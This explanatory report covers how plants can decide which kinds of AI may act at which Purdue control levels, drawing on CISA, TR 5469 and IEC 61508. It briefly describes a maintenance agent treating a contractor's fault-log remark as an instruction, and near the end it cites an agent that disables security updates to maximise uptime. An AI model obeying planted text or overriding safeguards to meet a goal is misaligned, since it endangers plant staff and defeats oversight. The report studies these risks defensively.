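# Deciding which kinds of AI system may act at which levels of a control hierarchy

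## Control levels, zones, conduits and kinds of AI

Factories, power stations and water utilities arrange their control systems in levels. At the bottom, small computers open valves and start motors, often several times a second. Above them, operators watch a whole process from a control room, and at the top, planners decide what to make next month. Engineers have numbered these levels since the late 1980s, and security specialists later used the numbers to divide plant networks. AI now has uses at every level. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies list at least one for each in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), called the joint OT guidance from here on. An organisation that adopts any of these uses must decide which kind of AI system may act at which level, and how far its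 actions may go.

Suppose the managers of a paper mill that makes its own steam receive three proposals. A vendor offers a predictor that uses vibration data to estimate when a feedwater pump will fail. The control engineers want a learned controller, trained in simulation, to adjust the boiler's fuel and air to save gas. The maintenance department wants an agent that reads the fault log, consults the manuals and prepares work orders. All three are AI, but their mistakes have different consequences. A wrong forecast leads to a needless inspection or a missed repair, while a wrong command from the learned controller affects the flame within seconds. The agent could do almost no harm or a great deal, depending on which accounts and programs it can use. A single policy on AI would either bar the low-risk predictor or allow the controller without the strict limits it needs, so the mill has to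 judge each system separately.

### Operational and information technology

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or drive physical processes. Information technology (IT) means an organisation's business computing, such as email, planning and finance systems. The mill's boiler controls are OT and its payroll is IT. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards institute NIST, counts building automation, transport systems and door-access systems as OT, as well as factory machinery.

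OT and IT need different handling. Staff can usually reboot a faulty office server, but rebooting a control system may stop production, and NIST notes that owners must often plan outages days or weeks ahead. Office equipment lasts three to five years, while control equipment lasts 10 to 15 or longer. In OT, human safety comes first and protection of the process second, whereas IT managers worry most about the confidentiality and integrity of data. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (Bohigas-Daranas, Latif-Martínez et al., 2026) describes the IT priorities as reversed in electrical substations, where availability ranks first and confidentiality last because a delay of seconds can damage equipment. An AI product that its supplier updates every few weeks therefore suits an office far better than a boiler house, where engineers must test each software change thoroughly before installing it.

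### The Purdue model, level by level

The Purdue model sorts plant and business systems into levels 0 to 5, from field devices to enterprise networks. Most activity at the lower levels consists of control loops. NIST describes a loop in which a sensor measures some property of the process, a controller compares the measurement with a setpoint (the target value), and an actuator such as a valve makes the correction. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that runs a machine or process step in real time. Operators adjust setpoints through a supervisory system, which is software for monitoring and commanding many controllers. Engineers call this system SCADA when the equipment is far apart, as on a pipeline, and a distributed control system (DCS) when the equipment is all on one site.

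The table follows the mill's boiler up through the levels. The response times in the table come from *Why Does the Enterprise Architecture Have Levels*, a page on the website of the Purdue Enterprise Reference Architecture (PERA), the larger planning method that includes the levels.

| Level | Device at the mill | Typical decision | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Feedwater valve | None of its own; it moves to the position the controller commands | Continuous |
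| 1: local controllers | Boiler PLC | How far to open the valve at this moment | Milliseconds to seconds |
| 2: local supervisory | Operators' DCS screen | What steam pressure the boiler should hold | Seconds to minutes |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Server that balances load between boilers | Which boiler should carry more of the load this hour | Minutes to hours |
| 4: business networks | Production-scheduling server | Which grade of paper to run tomorrow | Hours to days |
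| 5: enterprise networks | Corporate planning system | How much each of the company's mills should make next month | Days to weeks |

PERA also traces the data from one feedwater flow sensor. The Level 1 controller samples it several times a second to reposition a valve. Operators at Level 2 see a fresh value every five seconds. An optimiser at Level 3 uses one-minute averages, performance calculations at Level 4 use hourly totals, and planners at Level 5 need only monthly totals to schedule inspections of the feedwater heater. Some AI systems are therefore too slow for some levels, regardless of security. A language model that takes ten seconds to answer cannot reposition a valve several times a second, but the same delay hardly matters for scheduling inspections.

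The boundaries between levels are less fixed than they appear in the table. OPC Foundation's *ISA-95*, a summary of a standard for linking business and control systems, gives Level 4 a time frame of months, weeks and days, which is longer than the table's hours to days. A later PERA page notes that the same application may belong to Level 3 in one plant and Level 4 or 5 in another. It also lists three criteria besides response time for choosing a level: how fine-grained the data must be, how reliable the system must be, and how quickly staff can restore it after a fault or cyberattack.

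Failures at lower levels of the hierarchy have more immediate physical consequences. According to PERA, a plant that loses the network between its controllers and the operators' displays may have to shut down, whereas Level 5 computers can be idle for hours or even days with minor consequences. Mustard's *Excerpt #2*, from a book of industrial cybersecurity case studies, gives a design rule: each level must keep running when the level above it fails, and if the controllers fail, the plant must either run safely without them or allow a shutdown. If the mill's learned controller only supplies setpoints to the boiler's PLC, the PLC can keep holding the last good setpoint when the AI fails. If the learned controller replaces the PLC's own algorithm, nothing below it can take over the loop, so the mill needs a backup controller or a safe way to stop.

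A faulty PLC upsets one machine or process step, but a faulty command from a supervisory system can reach many controllers at once. In *The Purdue Model*, an introduction for the security training institute SANS, Mathezer writes that lower-level devices have more access to critical processes and fewer security features of their own, but that the most sensitive data and points of control are at Level 3, where most attackers also first enter the plant from the business network.

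Hazardous processes often also have a safety system, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. At the mill, it would cut the fuel if the burner flame went out. According to NIST, engineers often keep the safety system independent of the ordinary controls so that it still works if those controls fail, although some newer products combine both in one device.

### From a map of functions to a way of dividing networks

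The levels were originally a description of who does what. Rathwell, in *Who Developed the PERA Reference Model CIM?*, traces the first version to a committee of an international workshop at Purdue University, whose report Theodore Williams edited in May 1988. Li, in *A formalization and extension of the Purdue Enterprise Reference Architecture*, dates the wider architecture to December 1990. Williams published a book on it in 1992, so accounts such as Mathezer's place the model in the early 1990s. The levels helped manufacturers, who then wanted to link their computers from the shop floor to head office, plan those links.

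Williams, Rathwell and Li (1996), in *A Handbook on Master Planning and Implementation for Enterprise Integration Programs*, list the duties of each level. The lists include process control only at Levels 1 and 2, although a sentence elsewhere in the handbook also counts Level 3 among the controlling levels. Levels 3 and 4 draw up production schedules, and the management level at the top gathers and reports information without scheduling or controlling anything. They derive the hierarchy from the "ever-widening scope of authority" of its tasks. An AI system in the planning office that wrote setpoints directly to the boiler would therefore breach the model's division of duties even if every firewall let its messages through.

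Agents also fit the original scheme badly because it left out functions that need human innovation. The model covered only those that people could define "in mathematical or program terms", as PERA's *What is the Purdue Reference Model for CIM?* explains. In 1988, a technician used a fault log and manuals to work out why a pump kept tripping. The duty lists have no obvious place for software that does this.

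Mathezer stresses that nobody intended the model as a cybersecurity reference. Network engineers adopted it anyway because it shows where barriers can go. The main barrier runs between Levels 3 and 4, where OT meets IT. Many organisations place a buffer network there that was not in the original model. Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues label it Level 3.5. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels or zones, so a Level 4 machine cannot communicate directly with a device at Level 2 or below.

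Mustard treats the hierarchy purely as a set of functions, so he finds it acceptable for a Level 0 sensor to send data straight to a Level 3 monitoring application. His view concerns duties and NIST's concerns network traffic, but the two conflict in practice. The mill's failure predictor does a Level 3 job and needs vibration readings from Level 0. This arrangement fits the division of duties, but a firewall policy written strictly by level number would block the readings.

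### Zones and conduits

Security standards deal with such cases by grouping equipment according to the protection it needs. A zone is a group of assets that share the same security requirements. A conduit is a controlled path for communication between zones. Both terms come from ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. In the part on partitioning a plant and assessing the risk of each piece, the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2020) defines a conduit more exactly as a logical grouping of communication channels that share security requirements and connect two or more zones. Several cables and radio links can therefore make up one conduit if the same requirements apply to all of them.

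Two systems on the same level can belong to different zones. The boiler's PLC and the controller of its burner safety system both do Level 1 work and react within a fraction of a second. The mill might reasonably let an engineer adjust the PLC over the plant network mid-shift, but it should not allow this for the safety controller, because a mistake there could leave the burner without its last automatic protection. Their security requirements differ, so they need separate zones, and permission to send data to one does not extend to the other. Mathezer recommends the same approach on a larger scale, with each level split into several networks according to the role of the equipment and separate processes isolated from one another at Level 2.

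*How to Define Zones and Conduits*, a guide from ISA's cybersecurity alliance (ISAGCA), gives some practical rules. A zone may contain sub-zones, but a conduit may not contain sub-conduits or traverse more than one zone. The guide also notes that a single PLC can easily have links to ten or more conduits. Anyone who wants to keep an AI system away from a boiler has to check all of them, because the system could still reach the boiler through any path left open.

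Bohigas-Daranas and colleagues regard the Purdue model as a baseline and consider zones and conduits more flexible for modern, cloud-connected systems. Both remain useful for placing AI. The mill can use the level to determine how fast a system must respond and what duties go with its position, and the zone to determine how much protection the surrounding equipment needs.

### Kinds of AI

Plants have for decades used fixed rules, such as the ladder logic in many PLCs, and statistics, such as regression formulas that forecast demand. CISA and its partners count both as AI in a broad sense but concentrate on newer kinds because these raise more complex safety and security questions.

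A predictive model is a machine-learning model that outputs a forecast, class or score and takes no action itself. The mill's pump predictor learns from past records which vibration patterns tend to precede a breakdown.

A learned controller is a machine-learning system that outputs control actions, such as a new value for the boiler's air supply. Engineers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, commonly in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for good results.

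A large language model (LLM) takes in and produces text, and may give different answers to the same question. CISA explains that developers usually add this randomness on purpose.

An agent plans and acts through tools, which are functions it can call to read data or change something outside itself. Most agents are built around a language model, but CISA's definition also covers agents that combine other machine-learning techniques.

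Predictive models and learned controllers are harder to tell apart than these definitions suggest. CISA's list of Level 1 uses includes small predictive models on PLCs that help with load balancing and with "maintaining a known safe state". A forecast cannot balance a load by itself; another program has to turn it into a command. Once an engineer connects a pump predictor to a rule that stops the pump whenever the score passes 0.9, the pair acts on the process, even though the model has not changed. The published placement rule, which puts predictive models near the process and language models in the office, sorts systems by kind and so gives little guidance on such connections.

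### Six classes of authority

What an AI system may do to the plant needs a separate scale. The one below was created for this report and does not come from any standard. In this scale, a gate is a person or separate mechanism that must accept an action before it takes effect and that the AI system cannot alter. An operating envelope is a set of fixed limits on the values an AI system may command and how fast it may change them.

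| Authority class | What the AI system can do | Example at the mill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read exported data | A model sorts last year's boiler records by operating pattern for an energy study |
| 1 | Advise | The predictor warns operators that a pump will probably fail within three weeks |
| 2 | Propose changes that must pass a gate | The agent prepares a new pressure setpoint, which takes effect only after an engineer accepts it |
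| 3 | Change setpoints within fixed limits | The learned controller trims the boiler's air supply inside an operating envelope |
| 4 | Change control logic or limits, or set values without limits | An agent rewrites the PLC's program |
| 5 | Alter or disable a safety system | An AI system raises the pressure at which the boiler trips |

In class 1, a person reads the AI system's advice and makes any change by hand, while in class 2 the system prepares the change and a person only has to accept it. A tired operator may accept a prepared change with far less thought than making one would take, which is a reason to keep the classes separate. Classes 3 and 4 differ in who controls the limits, so a learned controller that can widen its own limits belongs in class 4, however small its usual adjustments are.

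In the joint OT guidance, CISA describes a predictive maintenance system that has read-only access to plant data and recommends when to take equipment out of service. This system is class 1. CISA suggests feeding the recommendations of such passive systems into the plant's existing change management process. If the system itself prepares the change and the process can refuse it, the system is class 2. Active systems that influence control directly belong in class 3 or 4, depending on their limits. CISA urges caution with them because problems can escalate before operators notice. For AI that updates control logic, which is class 4, CISA asks for safety thresholds or other triggers that bring in a person.

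The scale measures only a system's power over the physical process, not how often the system errs. An agent in a low class could still leak trade secrets or order the wrong spare parts.

### Where software runs, what it reads and what it changes

People often treat the location of an AI system as if it settled the other two questions. Mustard points out that moving an application to the cloud is a physical choice and leaves its place in the functional hierarchy unchanged. The reverse confusion is just as easy, since software installed right beside the process may have no power over it. Two systems at the mill could look like this:

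- An anomaly detector runs inside the boiler's PLC, at Level 1. It reads a handful of sensors and can only raise an alert, so it has class 1 authority.
- An optimiser runs in a supplier's data centre in another country. It reads the same sensors and writes new setpoints to the boiler, which gives it class 3 authority with an operating envelope and class 4 without one.

A rule based on location alone would treat the detector as the greater danger.

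A system can also be allowed to read data from a level without being allowed to change anything there. PERA gives the example of an engineering system at Level 5 that studies one-minute averages from Level 2 without sending commands to it. The mill can enforce this separation physically with a one-way gateway, a device that lets data out of the plant network and nothing back in. CISA likewise prefers designs in which OT sends its data out and the AI system has no persistent access to OT. Read access still carries risk. CISA warns that attackers can use a central store of operational data to plan a more targeted attack on the plant.

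For the maintenance agent, the three questions have to stay separate from the start. It runs on an office server and reads manuals and fault logs. If the only change it can make is to draft work orders that a supervisor must approve, it stays at class 2. If someone also gives it a login to the workstation from which engineers program the PLCs, it has class 4 authority over the boiler, even though it still runs on the office server.

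## Describe the AI system and the job it is given

Before the mill decides where its AI systems may act, its engineers need a written description of each one's technology and job.

### What the label "machine learning" hides

The mill's pump predictor might be a linear formula with four coefficients or a neural network with millions of parameters, both of which are machine learning. An engineer could read the formula's coefficients, check that stronger vibration always raises the score, and work out any forecast by hand, but nobody can interpret the neural network this way.

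The difference matters in ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024), which the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) has republished unchanged. If engineers can analyse and verify the learned parameters after training, they can treat the model much like ordinary safety software. If the parameters are too complex to understand, the engineers need other evidence that the model is safe. One product can contain both a trained network that is too complex to inspect and the program libraries that run it, which are conventional code that a reviewer can inspect.

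*A Formal Model for Artificial Intelligence Applications in Automation Systems* (2024) draws on an international AI vocabulary to describe a system by its type (symbolic rules or patterns learned from data), its task (such as classification, regression or generation) and its location (in the cloud, on site or both). These entries are a good start, but the mill could not learn from them how late an answer might arrive or what the plant would do with it.

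### Six properties to record

Engineers should record whether the system always gives the same output for the same input. If it does not, a successful test at commissioning is weaker evidence of how it will behave next month. Rare errors also appear sooner in systems close to the process, because those systems make far more decisions. A model that gives one bad answer in a million will, on average, give one about every three days if it adjusts a boiler valve at the mill four times a second, but only about every 2,700 years if it plans production once a day.

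A model that always gives the same output for the same input can still be erratic. According to TR 5469, tiny changes to an input can make a neural network produce a very different output, and ordinary noise may sometimes do the same. Two readings that look identical to an operator could therefore lead to different commands.

The description should record the system's longest response time, because an average hides the delays that matter. A boiler left for one minute on old air and fuel settings may lose its flame. A small neural network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic each time, so engineers can establish an upper limit on its response time on fixed hardware. A language model produces its answer piece by piece, so longer answers take more time. An agent may also wait for a tool or repeat a failed step.

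The range of outputs a system can produce depends partly on design choices. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, tried two statistical forms for a model that forecasts hydrogen concentration. One keeps every forecast between 0 and 100%. The other works with the logarithm of the concentration, which rules out negative values but still allows impossible ones above 100%. Somebody in an office would probably notice a concentration of 130%, but near the process another program may act on the number before anyone sees it.

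Learned systems are harder to verify than conventional software because their behaviour comes from data instead of a specification. A reviewer can trace a conventional program's decision back through its code. ISO/IEC warns that a learned model will be wrong wherever its training data lacks important cases. People can correct some of these errors if they read the output before it is used, but they can't do this when a controller acts several times a second, so the evidence that it works correctly has to exist before it is installed.

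Learning after deployment weakens that evidence, because the system no longer matches the version that engineers tested. A system that learns by trial and error is particularly dangerous if it tries random actions while connected to a hazardous process. Freezing the model avoids this, but the plant can still change around it. TR 5469 gives the example of a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage, which shifts the model's inputs. In another example, a machine runs faster than before, so a distance from the operator that the model learned to accept is now too short. The mill's record should state who may retrain or replace the model and which plant changes require new tests.

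The last property is whether text in the system's data can act as an instruction. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text and cannot reliably keep them apart. If a contractor writes in the fault log that someone should raise the pump's alarm limit, the maintenance agent may treat the remark as a task. The pump predictor reads only numbers, so an attacker could distort its predictions with false readings but could not give it a new task. An agent in the office that follows planted text might order the wrong part, and it could move equipment if it had a tool that writes to controllers.

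The table shows what to expect of each kind of AI before anyone has examined a particular product.

| Property | Predictive model | Learned controller | Language model | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same output for same input | Usually, once training has stopped | Usually, if it no longer tries random actions | Often not | Often not; its sequence of steps may also vary |
| Worst-case response time | Usually short and measurable | Usually short and measurable | Grows with the length of the answer | Grows with the number of steps and tool calls |
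| Bounded outputs | Yes, if the designers chose a bounded form | Only if engineers impose limits | No | No; its tools determine what it can do |
| Verifiable with existing methods | Simple models yes, neural networks only partly | Simple ones perhaps, neural networks only partly | Not at present | Not at present |
| Learning after deployment | Usually frozen, sometimes retrained | Possible, and hazardous on a live process | The supplier may replace the model | As for the language model; stored notes can also change its behaviour |
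| Text in data can act as an instruction | No | No | Yes | Yes, and it can lead to actions |

The record also needs the exact model and version, because products of the same kind can differ and two agents in the same job can behave differently.

### Technology classes and usage levels in TR 5469

TR 5469 deals with functional safety, the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. A safety function is one task that such a system performs, for example cutting off the burner's fuel. The basic standard for functional safety is IEC 61508. *AI at work* (2021) lists the standards derived from it for machinery and for the process industry. TR 5469 classifies an AI system along two axes.

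Technology classes describe how far existing safety methods apply:

- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review the AI with existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can identify additional methods to cover the rest.
- **Class III:** existing standards do not suffice, and nobody knows a set of additional methods that would.

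A linear pump predictor could qualify for class I. According to TR 5469, deep learning models more probably belong in class II or III. TR 5469 doesn't list language models separately, but under its definitions it is prudent to assume they are class III.

Usage levels describe how close the AI is to a safety function. There are six, listed here with examples from the mill.

| Usage level | Position of the AI | Example at the mill |
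|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety system, with automatic decisions possible | A neural network watches the burner flame and cuts the fuel |
| A2 | Inside a safety system, with no automatic decisions possible | A model in the burner safety system diagnoses a dirty flame sensor |
| B1 | Used only to develop a safety system, for a function that can decide automatically | A language model writes the logic that trips the burner |
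| B2 | Used only to develop a safety system, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model writes the safety system's diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The learned controller changes how often the boiler reaches its trip pressure |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of the AI's behaviour | A model sorts exported boiler records for an energy study |

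Some of these ratings depend on details of the plant. For example, a diagnostic at A2 deserves more scrutiny if the safety system relies on it than if it is one minor check among many. B1 covers AI that never runs in the plant, such as a coding assistant that stays on an office computer, though the logic it writes may run beside the burner for years.

Engineers then combine the AI's class with its usage level. For class I, the existing standards are enough at every level. For class II, levels A1 to C each need their own set of additional requirements. For class III at those levels, TR 5469 offers no method that reduces risk enough. At level D, the existing standards are enough for every class, and this is the only level at which the AI may keep learning after deployment. ISO/IEC presents the scheme as a non-binding example to guide engineers.

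The boundary between C and D is therefore important. TR 5469 illustrates C with an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate, which is how often the safety system has to act. Suppose the boiler reaches its trip pressure once in ten years and the trip fails on one demand in 1,000. A dangerous overpressure would then occur about once in 10,000 years. If the learned controller saves gas by running closer to the limit, so that the boiler reaches trip pressure every year, the interval falls to about 1,000 years. The risk is then ten times higher, even though the safety system is as reliable as before.

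A strict reading of the demand-rate example puts many ordinary uses in C. These include the pump predictor if the boiler trips on low water, because better maintenance of the feedwater pump would make such trips rarer. There is no accepted way to use a class III learned controller at C, even if it never interacts with the safety system.

### IEC 61508 and its successors

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1, the lowest, to 4. At higher levels, the function must fail less often and its software must meet stricter rules. The current edition, from 2010, includes a table of software techniques that marks AI-based fault correction "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. This entry covers only software that uses AI to recover from faults, and not, for example, a neural network that recognises flames. ISO/IEC observed in 2024 that mature functional safety standards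 did not deal with AI and that some expressly prohibited it.

The difficulty of showing that a neural network rarely fails helps to explain the caution. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition of Part 3, does not let anyone claim that a single safety system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 demands, where demands are infrequent. Using tests alone, an engineer would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a function fails at most once in 1,000 demands. To show the same for one in 100,000, they would need about 300,000. Engineers can also gain confidence in conventional software through specification and review, but they can do much less of either with a neural network.

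IEC's draft revision of Part 3, on which voting closed in May 2025, limits its requirements on AI to references to outside guidance. Under that wording, Part 3 itself would no longer grade AI techniques by SIL. The draft of Part 4 adds definitions of software technology classes, which correspond to classes I to III.

The drafts are inconsistent about class III. The scope of Part 1, which the British standards body BSI has posted for comment, says the standard applies to class I software, and to class II software together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. It omits class III software, although a note allows SILs to be used for the hardware that runs it. The scope of Part 3, also posted by BSI, includes all three classes. The difference may be a drafting mistake, since the two parts also cite different clause numbers for the same definitions. The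 mill should not read Part 3 as permission to put class III software in a safety function, because TR 5469 contains no adequate method for it.

TS 22440 is a technical specification, so it can set requirements, whereas TR 5469 only provides information. The German standards body DIN summarises Part 1 as requirements on properties, risk factors, methods and architectures, for use alongside existing safety standards. According to BSI, the series applies to every type of AI unless otherwise stated, with specific detail on machine learning and general guidance on how security threats affect safety. Comments on the ISO/IEC committee draft of Part 3, a collection of examples, closed on 11 April 2026, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

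The third edition of IEC 61508 is also unfinished. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association expects it in early 2027, but that forecast may be out of date, because the same page gives early 2026 for the voting draft, which IEC circulated a year earlier. DIN dates its German edition of that draft September 2026. For now, a mill that buys an AI system can use TR 5469 to describe it, but should not accept a supplier's claim of compliance with a finished TS 22440.

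### A hydrogen predictor that its designers rate at level D

Flehmig and colleagues applied the TR 5469 scheme to refuelling ships with compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen can burn in air once its concentration reaches 4%, and a leak may collect in the enclosed space around the ship's tank connections. When a sensor detects that concentration, an emergency shutdown closes the valves and stops the pumps. Because a shutdown is costly and disruptive, the researchers wanted to warn operators early enough to deal with a leak before it triggers one.

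The system works in two stages. After a sensor first detects hydrogen, a group of small neural networks estimates the leak rate from ten seconds of readings. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty, then forecasts how the gas will spread. The calculation takes seconds for a modest number of sensors, while a conventional fluid simulation takes hours. Operators see the forecast and its uncertainty and decide what to do, so the system has class 1 authority.

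The researchers assign it to level D because a conventional logic controller runs the emergency shutdown separately. That controller closes the valves whatever the AI predicts, even though both may read the same sensors. The design also includes a check on incoming data and a monitor for unusual AI behaviour. A fault in either could cause an unnecessary action but could not block the shutdown.

The accuracy figures support keeping the AI out of the shutdown itself. Its average error in concentration is about 1.8 percentage points, nearly half the 4% limit, so the real concentration could easily be above the limit when the AI forecasts 3%. Its average error in the leak rate, 0.052 grams per second, is larger than the smallest leak in the experiments, which was 0.04 grams per second. The data came from 32 tests, 22 physical and ten simulated, in a 5.8-metre channel with an open end. This is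 enough to test the idea, but far fewer than the thousands of trials a safety function would need, and a ship's tank space has a different shape from the channel.

The level D rating is open to challenge. The system is meant to prevent shutdowns, so if it works, it lowers the demand rate on the safety system, and TR 5469 gives this effect as an example of level C. The system could also raise the demand rate if operators trusted a low forecast and delayed closing a valve. However, TR 5469 elsewhere allows either C or D for tools that show human supervisors the likely outcomes of a decision, which gives the researchers' rating some support.

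C seems the better rating. The separate controller protects the shutdown from the AI, but level D requires that the AI have no effect on the safety function, and changing how often the shutdown must act is an effect. Flehmig and colleagues mention that the model could keep learning during operation at D but not at C. At C they would also have to show that the technology is at least class II and meet additional requirements.

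### Autonomy scales from office systems

Suppliers of agents often describe them by degree of autonomy. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, proposes a model called AAM/5C for large corporate IT systems, with five levels:

- **Level 0:** people do everything by hand, following written procedures.
- **Level 1:** scripts carry out routine tasks, but people start them and interpret the results.
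- **Level 2:** software detects problems and suggests actions, and a person decides.
- **Level 3:** software makes decisions within preset, reversible limits while a person supervises.
- **Level 4:** software manages the whole operating cycle, but every action needs authorisation under a signed policy.

Goujon gives each level a typical time for recovering from a fault, from two to four hours at Level 0 to under a minute at Level 4. The Level 4 figure is a design target, and the others are illustrations. On this scale, faster recovery counts as progress, which makes sense for a website that has slowed down. On a boiler, faster action also leaves operators less time to stop a mistake. The mistake can also be harder to reverse, since a burst tube cannot be undone the way a change in web traffic routing can.

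A system at Level 4, the top of this scale, can be below the top of the authority scale. At Level 4, an AI model proposes an action, a separate rule-based policy engine approves or refuses it, and an enforcement point checks the approval before the action is carried out. If the AI cannot alter the engine or the enforcement point, they form a gate, and the system has only class 2 authority. The gate's protection depends on its rules, and Goujon acknowledges that the guarantee covers only what the policy can express. For example, a rule that identifies every unsafe boiler pressure is harder to write than one that allows the agent to change the pressure, because it requires knowledge of the boiler.

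TR 5469 also includes a general automation scale, which runs from no automation to a system that can change its own goals or operating domain. The scale measures independence from people, not consequences. An ordinary PLC that controls the boiler unaided ranks high on the scale even though it contains no machine learning.

The last table rates four arrangements at the mill. All four are at usage level C because each can affect how often the boiler trips, even though one can only issue warnings and another can rewrite the boiler's program. Usage levels leave out this difference in power and any damage that does not affect safety, such as a spoiled batch of paper. Goujon's levels leave out physical harm, and none of them covers an agent that acts alone without preset limits or authorisation.

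| Arrangement at the mill | TR 5469 usage level | AAM/5C autonomy level | Authority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump predictor warns operators | C | 2 | 1 |
| Maintenance agent drafts work orders for approval | C | 2 | 2 |
| Learned controller trims the air supply within an operating envelope | C | 3 | 3 |
| Maintenance agent has a login for programming the boiler's PLC | C | None fits | 4 |

If the same login also gave access to the burner safety controller, the agent would have class 5 authority. Level C would no longer describe the agent, because it could change the safety function directly.

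## Choose a starting level from the published guidance

Once the mill's engineers have described each system, they can look for a possible starting level. The most direct published source is the table of AI uses by level in the joint OT guidance that CISA and its partners issued on 3 December 2025. The placement rule, in the sentence above the table, is that organisations typically use machine-learning techniques, such as predictive models, at Levels 0 to 3, and language models at Levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant.

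### The joint OT guidance, row by row

The first three columns below paraphrase the agencies' table. The last column adds the authority class each use would have on this report's scale.

| Level | Kind of AI | Example uses | Authority class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Mainly predictive models | Devices supply data for training models or for spotting significant deviations | None; the devices only supply data |
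| 1: local controllers | Small, pre-trained predictive models on some modern PLCs and similar devices | Detecting local anomalies, balancing loads, maintaining a known safe state | 1 for detecting anomalies; 3 or higher if the model's output drives the other two |
| 2: local supervisory | Mainly predictive models | Finding early signs of equipment faults in SCADA or DCS data and alerting operators | 1 |
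| 3: site-wide supervisory | Mainly predictive models for maintenance; no kind specified for advice to operators | Predicting maintenance needs from stored plant data; recommending actions to operators | 1 |
| 4 and 5: business and enterprise networks | AI systems including agents and language models; no kind specified for data analysis | Improving business processes; analysing OT and IT data together to measure operations, detect threats and choose defences | 0 or 1 for analysis; for agents, it depends on their tools |

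Most of these uses are advisory. Below Level 4, only load balancing and keeping a safe state act on the process, so the table gives little support for letting predictive models control equipment just because they run near it.

The table also has no row for the mill's learned controller. The agencies mention reinforcement learning as a machine-learning technique, but none of their examples is a system that learned by trial and error to adjust a process. The general phrase "machine-learning techniques" would put the controller somewhere in Levels 0 to 3, but it doesn't indicate how much the controller may do there.

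The pump predictor fits Level 3 well. The guidance, co-written by CISA and the Australian cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), includes a fictional assessment of a similar system, which should detect generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator in the example wants 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires that data collection never push total network use above 80% of capacity. The only risk in the example is that staff replace equipment too early. The mill should add the risk that the model misses a failure, because losing a feedwater pump without warning could cost far more than replacing one early. The agencies also recommend checking whether a simpler, established technology would do the job before choosing AI.

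### Typical uses, voluntary advice and one near-prohibition

The word "typically" describes common practice and does not mean that a predictive model is safe at Level 1 or that a language model is unsafe at Level 2. CISA calls the examples "established and potential" applications, so some may not yet be in regular use. According to its disclaimer, the document is voluntary, so a mill that wants a binding placement rule has to write one into its own policy.

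CISA and ASD's ACSC expect suppliers to offer more devices with AI for "engineering and modifying control", which would give AI class 4 authority right beside the process. The agencies advise buyers to insist on contracts that let them turn AI features off.

The agencies' firmest restriction, in a separate table of risks, is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Safety here means physical safety, not cybersecurity. The agencies advise against this use because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

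This restriction concerns a type of decision, so it applies at every level. Suppose an operator asks a language model on an office server whether a boiler can keep running with a faulty water-level gauge. If the operator follows the answer without checking it, the model has in effect made a safety decision, even though it has only class 1 authority and no connection to the boiler.

The agencies do not specify which other kinds of AI they mean by "AI such as LLMs." They cannot mean all AI, because their broad definition includes ladder logic and some conventional safety systems. A cautious mill would apply the phrase to any model that engineers cannot show to be reliable, including many neural networks.

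### Autonomous defence and the known safe state

Two entries in the agencies' table fit badly with the rest of their advice. One, in the description of Levels 4 and 5, mentions "autonomous defense for both OT and IT systems". Such software might detect an intrusion and respond without waiting for a person, for instance by blocking a connection. It would run on the business network, but some of its actions would take effect in the plant.

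If the software misclassified a supplier's maintenance session as an attack and blocked all traffic to the boiler's controllers, the operators would lose their displays and might have to shut the boiler down, stopping production. Software that only reports suspicious traffic has class 1 authority. Rating software that can block any connection as class 4 is prudent because it can interrupt control without fixed limits, even though it does not change setpoints. Such software would also need standing access to the plant network, which the agencies elsewhere advise against for AI systems.

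The other entry, the Level 1 use of small models for "maintaining a known safe state", can be read in two ways. The model might help an ordinary controller keep the boiler within its normal range, while a separate safety system cuts the fuel if the boiler becomes dangerous. Or the model itself might detect the danger and shut the boiler down. In that case the model would be part of a safety function, at usage level A1 in TR 5469, where there may be no acceptable way to use a neural network.

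The first reading fits better with the agencies' warning that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of OT environments, so the mill should not cite this row to justify putting a learned model inside its burner safety system.

### The joint agent guidance limits tasks, not levels

In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. This joint agent guidance mainly covers agents built on language models and introduced into IT environments. It does not mention the Purdue levels, and it refers readers to the joint OT guidance for governing AI in OT.

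The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. This limit applies to tasks, so moving an agent to the office does not by itself satisfy it. In one of the agencies' examples, an agent that must maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots, which could also happen on an ordinary business server.

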